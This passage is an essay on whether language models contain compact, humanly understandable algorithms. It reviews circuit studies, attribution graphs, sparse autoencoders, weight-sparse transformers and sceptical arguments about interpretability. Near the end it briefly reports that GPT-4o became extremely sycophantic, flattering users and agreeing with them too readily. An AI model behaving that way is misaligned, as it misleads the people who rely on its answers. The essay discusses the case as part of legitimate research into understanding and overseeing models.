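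Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether connections found for only one version, such as the one with rare words, do something specific to that version. When they added these connections to those shared by all five versions, accuracy on the other versions rose 81% to 97% as much as on the original version, depending on the model. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five versions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model but the smallest. Heads that attend to the previous word and induction heads, both also found in Wang and colleagues' circuit, were especially common in the shared part. When the researchers swapped the model's internal activity between versions, the model gave the answer implied by the swapped activity at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model.

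A method that never finds differences would have produced the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring copying and the other a memorised answer. The method correctly found different circuits with different functions in those models. Results for a second task, subject-verb agreement, were similar to those for copying.

I think this is good evidence against treating every difference between circuits as a different algorithm. The experiments didn't examine individual features or positions in the text, so they don't show that there is only one algorithm at every level of detail. Copying is also an unusually uniform task. For the task of identifying indirect objects, Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found systematically different circuits for different sentence templates in GPT-2 small. They also cite Tigges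 and colleagues, who found that the algorithm for this task stayed stable during the training of Pythia models while the heads carrying it out changed. A description in terms of head types therefore seems to hold more widely than a list of particular heads.

The study also shows how lenient some tests of circuits are. Many researchers test a circuit with all the connections out of its components, including those the search had deleted. Doing this raised the accuracy of the shared part of the circuit in the largest model by 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' 87% also comes from a circuit of whole heads with their connections to one another intact, so it is little evidence of which of those connections matter.

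### Attribution graphs

A single head or neuron can do several unrelated jobs, which limits how clearly these components can explain a behaviour. Anthropic's attribution graphs, like the one showing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, use features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's hidden layers. It has millions of features, but only a few can be active at a time, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. The resulting "replacement model" uses this network in place of the hidden layers and keeps the original attention layers. Errors in the imitation accumulate from layer to layer. Even with the largest set of features, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's only about half the time.

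To explain the answer to a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At every layer and position in the text, they add an error term, which is the difference between what the original hidden layer produced and what the features produced. They also fix how much each attention head attends to each position at its original value. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Because attention is fixed, one feature's influence on another is its activity multiplied by a weight. If a feature receives a total input of 10, for example, 6 might come from one earlier feature, 3 from another and 1 from error terms. After removing the weakest influences, the researchers group similar features by hand and draw the result as a diagram.

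The error terms guarantee the exact match in outputs, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right. Even if the features captured nothing, the error terms would supply everything and the output would still match. The evidence for the graph depends on how much of the influence passes through features, and on whether changing a feature in the original model has the effect that the graph predicts.

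Fixing attention also leaves unexplained why heads attend where they do. In the sentence about Mary and John, the important step is that the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. An attribution graph holds that choice fixed, so it could show that the word "Mary" led to the answer "Mary" without explaining why the model picked her. The S-inhibition heads, central to Wang and colleagues' explanation, work by changing where other heads attend.

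Lindsey and colleagues judged their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They counted a prompt if they learned something from its graph, even if they could not explain the behaviour fully. Compact algorithms could still exist in the other cases, because the imitation network may have missed the relevant features. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so finding a general algorithm requires comparing many graphs to see what they have in common.

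Common measures can overstate how well features capture a model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes this point about sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features. Researchers often report how much the model's loss rises when they insert the autoencoder. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the autoencoder, and would be 10 if the layer's activity were deleted. The autoencoder then "recovers" 95% of the loss. But lowering a language model's loss from 2.4 to 2.0 can take a great deal of extra training, so much of what the model has learned may be missing. Bushnaq notes that an autoencoder could capture only half of the features, or even a tenth, and might still raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit.

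### Activity that may not divide into features

The missing part may also be something that no list of features could capture, since finding many features doesn't show that a network contains nothing else. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that networks represent some things as directions in activation space. The strong claim is that every mechanism in a network can be usefully broken down into such directions, each with its own specific function. The post describes the weak claim as well supported and the strong one as much more speculative.

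One objection is that a network can act on something without representing it explicitly. For example, two chess programs might both tend to bring out their queen early. The first contains a rule that gives extra points for early queen moves. The second compares many possible continuations and often chooses such a move, but a complete list of its stored variables wouldn't include a preference for early queen moves. One reader suggested in the comments that a language model's goals could be similar, which would make them much harder to find.

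A second objection is that even if a network understands a concept because a feature for it becomes active, something must still explain how that feature comes to stand for the concept. One answer is that a feature gets its meaning from what the network does with it. If so, we have to understand how the network uses its features first, and a dictionary of labelled features can't replace that work.

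If a network had one true set of features, larger or better-tuned autoencoders should eventually settle on it, but the author knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. Some representations, such as those of numbers in GPT-J, are also circular and don't reduce to independent directions. A whole circle could be counted as one feature, but each such exception makes the hypothesis vaguer and harder to test.

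None of these arguments proves that the unexplained part of any given graph can't be described in terms of features. Some of it surely comes from imperfect training of the imitation network. The reader who raised the point about goals also noted that current methods can't distinguish between a network that doesn't use features and one whose features people can't understand. The author replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the feature picture would be evidence for the first possibility. In a later review of the post, the author wrote that the title would have been better with "is wrong" than with "could be wrong", but still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring a model.

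If the strong claim is false, attribution graphs will never cover everything, but compact algorithms may still exist. For example, rotation around a circle is a compact algorithm that one can state without dividing the circle into separate features.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models that were more likely to contain small circuits, instead of searching for such circuits in ordinary models. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to very few others.

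Gao et al. (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, then tested them on 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models that predict code equally well.

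The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron in the first hidden layer is active for any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. This explanation covers where the head attends and why, whereas an attribution graph would have taken the attention pattern as given.

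Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the researchers confirmed that it does. They understood the circuit well enough to predict when it would be wrong, which researchers have rarely managed for circuits in ordinary language models.

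For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves the trade-off, but they have not managed to keep circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 124 million weights in total.

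Training can thus produce compact and faithful circuits, at least for simple tasks and in weak models, but this doesn't show whether ordinary training does. The 16-fold difference suggests that an ordinary model spreads the same behaviour over many more connections, though a better choice of components might reveal a smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues also report early attempts to explain an existing ordinary model using a sparse one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. In a few cases, changing an interpretable part of the sparse model and translating the change had the expected effect on the ordinary one. Whether such an explanation is faithful to the ordinary model depends on how much of the computation happens in the maps.

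## Language modelling as a whole

It takes one sentence to describe a task like adding two numbers or choosing between two names. A language model's actual task is to predict the next token of any text, which draws on grammar, arithmetic, the plots of novels and the capitals of countries. Nobody has explained how a model does all of this, so the debate over whether a compact explanation could exist relies mostly on general arguments.

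### A terabyte and a paragraph

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott, bluntly states the sceptical case. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could compress the weights into such an explanation. If someone could, they add, the model itself could probably be made far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system in the first place. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

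This is a convincing argument that a paragraph can't explain a language model, but few people claim that one could. Olah expected something more like a large computer program. A one-gigabyte explanation would be a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights, so it would count as compact in the sense used here, though it would still fill about 1,700 long books. People already work with descriptions of that size. No one reads all of an operating system's source code, but a programmer can look up the part relevant to a particular fault.

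The point about smaller models is right in at least one case, since a one-line program can replace the 227,000 weights of the network that adds modulo 113. The network's inefficiency did not make the explanation of it any worse. Such a large reduction would be more surprising in language models, because companies have strong financial reasons to look for one. Even so, a network may need more weights to learn a solution than to carry it out.

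Hinton's remark assumes that people would have found the rules if they existed. Decades of failed attempts to write vision programs by hand are good evidence that no single page of rules can recognise pedestrians, but much weaker evidence that ten thousand rules couldn't, because nobody would have written that many down.

### Knowledge and procedure

Some of the length of a full account is unavoidable because language models store facts. For example, almost no table of a million random 16-bit entries has a description much shorter than 16 million bits, by the same counting argument that applies to lists of weights. But the procedure for using the table takes only a few lines: read the row number, go to that row and output its contents. Someone who knows those lines understands how the system works, even if they don't know what is in row 500,000.

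In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) use facts about balloons as an example of knowledge that resembles the entries in such a table. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and red ones appear in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any shorter rule. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of objects and, by one estimate, store about 1.5 megabytes of information about their own language. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working model comes from the world, and that this part can't be compressed much.

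That seems right for facts, but it explains little about the procedure. If a language model were a short procedure plus a long list of facts, researchers could explain the procedure and treat the facts as a reference work.

But we can divide any network this way. The code that runs a transformer takes a few hundred lines, and we could call the weights its data. Every language model would then already have a compact procedure, but we wouldn't understand it any better. The random table is different because we can read each entry separately, and changing row 7 changes only the answer for row 7. A useful division of a language model would need data with roughly this property.

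It isn't clear that language models store facts so neatly. Nanda's attempt to explain how they recall facts failed, and the attention heads that He and colleagues certified for naming capitals show where the answer passes through but not how the model stores it.

The procedure might be long as well. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. No one knows a compact way to judge a Go position at a glance. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would still improve play, and writers of instructional books have largely failed to distil the game. Lillicrap and Kording expect a system that does many things at a human level to be even harder to compress than one that only plays Go.

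Perfect play in Go does have a short description. A program that fits on a page could follow every possible sequence of moves to the end and choose a move that does best against the best replies, but no computer could ever finish running it. Go seems to lack a description that is both short and fast, which is the kind needed to explain a network. A network produces its answer in a fixed and fairly small number of steps, so it can't be running a program that would need longer than the age of the universe.

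### The recipe for a network

Lillicrap and Kording think there may be a short description of how a network is built and trained, even if there is none of the trained network itself. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, and the rest comes from the data. They consider it more useful to understand how a network is built and trained, because researchers can vary that process and apply it to new problems, whereas the weights alone only help with the original task. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns, at least for now, although they accept that a network trained on images may eventually become understandable.

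A network's training code, data and random seed can, in principle, completely describe its weights, because repeating the training with them would produce exactly the same network. For modular addition, a few lines of code generate the data too, so this whole recipe is much shorter than the weights. But it doesn't mention the circles and rotation that the network uses to add, and Nanda and colleagues had to examine the trained network to discover them. A description can therefore be compact and reproduce every weight without explaining how the network gets its answers.

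A language model's recipe isn't short either once it includes the data. Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 20 terabytes, more than the weights of most models. Without the seed, we also can't determine from the code and data which of several possible mechanisms a particular network has. The thirty parity networks learned the same task but needed different numbers of units to carry the answer.

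The training recipe explains some things that the weights alone can't, such as why a network learned rotation rather than memorisation. How a network was trained is a different question from what it computes, and one may have a short answer even if the other doesn't.

### Edge cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a great deal by identifying its core features, but argue that this loses the long tail of unusual cases for which no simple rule gives the right answer. They add that these are often the cases where risks arise. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people looking for explanations tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

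Compression doesn't have to lose anything, however. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers in a million cases, and a rule of 1,000 bits predicts 99% of them. Specifying which 10,000 cases are exceptions takes about 81,000 bits. Together, the rule and the exceptions take about 82,000 bits, roughly a twelfth of the full list of answers, and reproduce every answer. But the rule makes up only about 1% of this description, and anyone who learns only the rule will miss any dangerous case among the exceptions.

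Even a small unexplained share of a language model's performance could account for many of its abilities. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between researchers from around 2023, discusses how much of a model's performance an explanation has to recover. Performance here means how well the model still predicts text once the explanation replaces part of it, which is similar to the measure used for sparse autoencoders. One participant pointed out that GPT-2 small gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this measure, because knowing basic grammar already improves predictions enormously. The participant roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model only as good as GPT-3.5. The unexplained 2% could then include every ability that GPT-4 has and GPT-3.5 lacks. For large models, the participant put the threshold at about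 99%.

Another participant found this point compelling but doubted that the threshold had to be so high. The important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might lie in a few places, which researchers could study directly.

Explanations at the time fell far short of 99%. The participants guessed that code performing strict induction (finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the word that followed it) would recover 10% to 20% of what an induction head contributes. The best explanation they knew was of a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the scores of words that have already appeared. It recovered 77% of the head's effect, or 30% to 40% when the researchers made it more specific.

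The edge-case argument is very strong if the aim is to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour of any kind. It matters less if researchers already know which behaviour worries them, because they can then explain that behaviour thoroughly and ignore most of the rest.

### Systems without shortcuts

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome without, in effect, running it. The Earth's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Ecosystems are plausibly irreducible, because many local interactions affect what happens next. Some sceptics argue that if an advanced AI system is irreducible, nobody can predict its behaviour better by studying its internals than by running it in the same environment.

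Rule 30, a procedure for updating a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, shows why this doesn't rule out a compact algorithm. A cell is 1 in the next row if exactly one of two statements is true: (1) its left neighbour is 1, or (2) the cell itself, its right neighbour, or both are 1. If the first row contains a single 1, the cell in that position takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 over the first five rows. Nobody has found a fundamentally faster way to get its value in the millionth row than to work through the rows before it. Yet the whole rule fits in eight bits, one for each combination of values in three cells.

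A computation is irreducible if no method predicts its result much faster than running it, and compact if it has a short description. The cellular automaton Rule 30 appears to be irreducible, but it is certainly compact. An explanation of how a language model picks its next token can likewise be correct even if it doesn't let us predict the token faster than running the model.

The argument does limit what people could do with an explanation. Even with a perfect account of a model, they might be unable to predict what it will do after a thousand steps on the internet, where each step depends on how other people and programs respond. But many questions don't require such predictions. The definition of Rule 30 makes it obvious that a change in one cell can spread by at most one cell per step, even in rows that nobody has computed. A proof that a network's accuracy is at least 95% is useful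 in the same way.

Most proponents of the argument accept that coarse descriptions of complex systems can support reliable but limited predictions. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, and they want researchers to start from higher-level properties of AI systems. Lillicrap and Kording are more doubtful about such comparisons. A few numbers such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and their past states soon stop mattering, whereas every neuron in a brain may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. If trained networks resemble brains in this respect, coarse descriptions of them may not work very well either.

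### Many small skills

The arguments so far don't say how long a full account would be. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a hypothesis from which one can estimate it. They wanted to explain scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as the model gets larger. They assume that:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.
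2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law, so a few are needed very often and a great many are needed rarely.

Specifically, the share of predictions that need the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number. A model that has learned the first n skills falls short only on predictions that need a later one, and these make up a share roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If each skill uses the same number of weights, a model with ten times as many weights learns ten times as many skills, so its excess loss (the part that further learning could remove) falls as a power of its size. The smooth curve is then an average over many small, sudden improvements.

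They first checked that this can happen in a simple case by training small networks on 500 subtasks at once. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some appeared much more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the loss on individual subtasks fell abruptly once the network was large enough.

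The evidence from language models is less clear. In the Pythia family, the loss on ordinary text followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the six smaller models, but the seventh and largest didn't fit. Predictions improved suddenly at a certain model size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. They also acknowledge that learning may not be discrete, and call the assumption that all learning is discrete probably their riskiest.

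To find the skills, they also took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts correctly and confidently, and grouped those for which training would adjust the weights in similar directions. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the hypothesis is right, the group sizes should follow a power law in rank with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the hypothesis but is a weak test of it.

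Other theories derive the same kind of scaling law from smooth processes, so the law alone is no reason to believe in discrete skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shares the premise of discrete skills but reports that the 2023 model, while accurate about the effect of model size, usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the hypothesis to derive a formula for training when text is scarce, on the grounds that reading the same text again doesn't create new rare skills. It doesn't test whether the skills exist.

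Suppose the hypothesis is true, and a model has learned a billion skills. The number is only an illustration, since nobody has counted them. With the exponent of 0.083 from the Pythia models, we can calculate how many skills an account must describe to cover a given share of the occasions on which the model uses one:

| Share of uses covered | Skills described |
|---|---|
| 50% | 360 |
| 90% | 8.5 million |
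| 99% | 560 million |
| 100% | 1 billion |

The first half requires very few skills, and researchers would probably discover those first. The number required then rises steeply, and going from 90% to 99% alone takes about 550 million more. If the participants who discussed a 99% threshold were roughly right, describing only the common skills would achieve little, because reaching that threshold requires more than half of all the skills.

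Such an account could still be compact. If each skill occupies 1,000 weights of 16 bits and takes 200 bits to describe, the account is 80 times shorter than the weights. For a billion skills, it would take up 25 gigabytes. Its length would grow in proportion to the size of the model.

The estimate assumes that each skill needs its own description. Many skills might instead be entries in the same table, as with capitals of countries, or follow from a common template, which could make the account much shorter. The same question is still open for Othello-GPT's rules. Michaud and colleagues write that, if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta, which people might then translate into something like code and run without the network, though the enumeration could be almost all of the work.

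### Explaining a single answer

A model with a billion skills may use only a few of them at a time. If one answer depends on 20, specifying which 20 takes about 540 bits, so the list fits easily into a paragraph. A model's size therefore doesn't prevent short explanations of single answers.

Readers of such a list must be able to look up what each skill does. Even then, some answers may depend on too many things for a short list to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who chooses one parking space over the one next to it. Sometimes there is an obvious reason, such as shade from a tree, but often countless small factors contribute and the driver can't say what they were. If a model's answer results from thousands of weak influences, a list of the 20 strongest leaves out most of what happened. Attribution graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts,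 which suggests that some answers have short explanations but doesn't settle whether the rest do.

Understanding a model's answers one at a time is enough to investigate an incident, but not to establish that the model will never do something, because that claim also covers all the answers nobody has looked at.

### Learning as a search for programs

The most ambitious argument for compact algorithms is that training is a kind of program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits the data. Many researchers at leading AI companies think networks succeed because training tends to find simple programs made of small reusable parts. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal in which a learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can do this, but training may get a similar result by other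 means.

Some of the evidence comes from inside networks. The modular addition network replaced memorised answers with a general method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that estimates of a network's description length typically fall during such transitions. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers traced a car detector to earlier detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network uses the same edge detectors for many objects, much as a program calls the same subroutine from several places.

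There is also indirect evidence from how few parameters networks need. Approximating an arbitrary, moderately smooth function of 100 inputs to within an error of 0.1 can take on the order of 10^50 parameters. Networks learn functions of a million pixels with far fewer, so those functions must have some special structure. A good candidate is that they are built up from simple steps, since a network of manageable size can represent anything that a reasonably small logical circuit can compute. Deep networks also represent some functions with exponentially fewer units than shallow ones, and these tend to be functions that can be computed in stages.

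A well-known experiment from 2017 provides similar evidence. Researchers trained an image classifier on photographs with the correct labels and then on the same photographs with random labels. It fitted both sets, but it generalised only from the correct labels. The network had enough capacity to memorise the correct labels too, yet it learned a solution that generalised. Supporters of the hypothesis attribute this to a preference for simple programs.

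They also acknowledge two large gaps. First, it isn't clear what it means for a set of weights to contain one program and not another. If someone gradually changes the weights of a network that has a certain subroutine into those of a network that lacks it, the behaviour changes smoothly, so there is no natural point at which the subroutine disappears. Second, nobody can fully explain how training would find simple programs so efficiently. Known methods of searching for short programs take exponentially long, while training makes small local adjustments to the weights and finishes in a reasonable time.

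The evidence inside networks is also selective. Clean results are rare, and most come from small networks or from designs that keep connections sparse. Supporters reply that other networks also contain compact algorithms but are harder to read. A microprocessor running a game would also look like a mess to someone who recorded its transistors one at a time. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because both tidy and messy networks are compatible with it.

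Even if the hypothesis is true, a language model may not have a compact description. A preference for simplicity leads to the simplest program that predicts the data well, and for all the text on the internet that program might be enormous, because it would have to contain facts about every subject the text covers, including balloons. The hypothesis is a good reason to expect a model to be made of parts that each do something definite, but it doesn't limit how many parts there are.

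### What a failed search shows

Researchers can prove that a short and faithful description exists by finding one, but failing to find one proves very little, because no general method can compute the length of an object's shortest description.

No program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string of bits. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. The second program would be perhaps a few thousand bits long, but it would be a complete description of that string, which contradicts the string having no description shorter than a million bits. So the first program can't exist. A similar argument shows that any fixed set of sound mathematical axioms can prove that a string's shortest description is longer than a given length only up to some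 limit, even though almost all long strings have no short description.

A limit on running time makes the problem solvable in principle, since someone could try every program up to a given length and stop each one after a fixed number of steps. But there are about 2^1000 programs of up to 1,000 bits, which is too many to try in practice. Data that looks random may also come from a short program. For example, the binary digits of π pass standard tests for randomness, but a short program can generate any number of them.

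A failed search for a compact algorithm is evidence that the network doesn't contain one, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find an algorithm that did exist. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a network contains one. If researchers would find an existing algorithm 90% of the time, a failure should lower that estimate to 9%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall to 41%. Testing the methods on systems that people already understand helps show how often they succeed. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran video games. The methods revealed some structure but not how the processor works, so their failure on a brain would be only weak evidence that the brain can't be understood. ARC has not been able to explain even a network with 432 weights, so at present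 we should expect attempts to explain a language model to fail whether or not it contains a compact algorithm.

The asymmetry helps the hopeful side only if the descriptions that researchers find are correct, and Hendrycks and Hiscott list several that held up poorly under further testing. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on, but a 2020 study found that some of them barely changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the network with random values. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used another dataset. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to identify the parts involved in answering multiple-choice questions, and those parts worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.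 These cases show that a plausible description needs further testing, but they don't show that compact algorithms are absent.

### Ambition and pragmatism

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should receive fewer resources, and that plans for AI safety should assume it won't succeed. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers identify patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model's behaviour. The experiments in which He and colleagues switched refusal on and off with a single direction suggest that the approach can work without an explanation of the mechanism.

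Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues against the claim that complex models are bound to be uninterpretable. He thinks neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists aren't discouraged by their task, and he thinks AI researchers should be just as ambitious. Current methods may fail, but he sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

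Complete access to a network and the network's determinism are good reasons for researchers not to give up, but they bear on whether an explanation can be found, not on whether a compact one exists. A table of random numbers, for example, can be fully accessible and deterministic without having a shorter description.

Potts also concedes that although interpretability has improved AI systems, he can't point to a success in safety. The discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better designs for some language models. But when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its instructions and the later stages of its training. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to detect or solve the problem. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks,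 Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. In March 2025, its researchers said they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Late in 2025, its interpretability team adopted a more pragmatic approach, judging research by whether it helps with a concrete problem rather than by how much of a network it explains. This is a decision about which research is most useful, and one can agree with it and still believe that compact algorithms exist.

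Other researchers have kept the ambitious goal but changed what they are trying to explain. Gao and colleagues turned to sparse models, and ARC to very small networks. Both approaches fit the sceptics' advice in the earlier debate to establish whether the ambitious hopes are realistic before extending mediocre explanations to larger models. The sceptics still thought it reasonable to put some resources into the field. The more hopeful side agreed that the work was not yet practically useful, but thought that discoveries such as induction heads had at least shown that not everything inside a model is incomprehensible.
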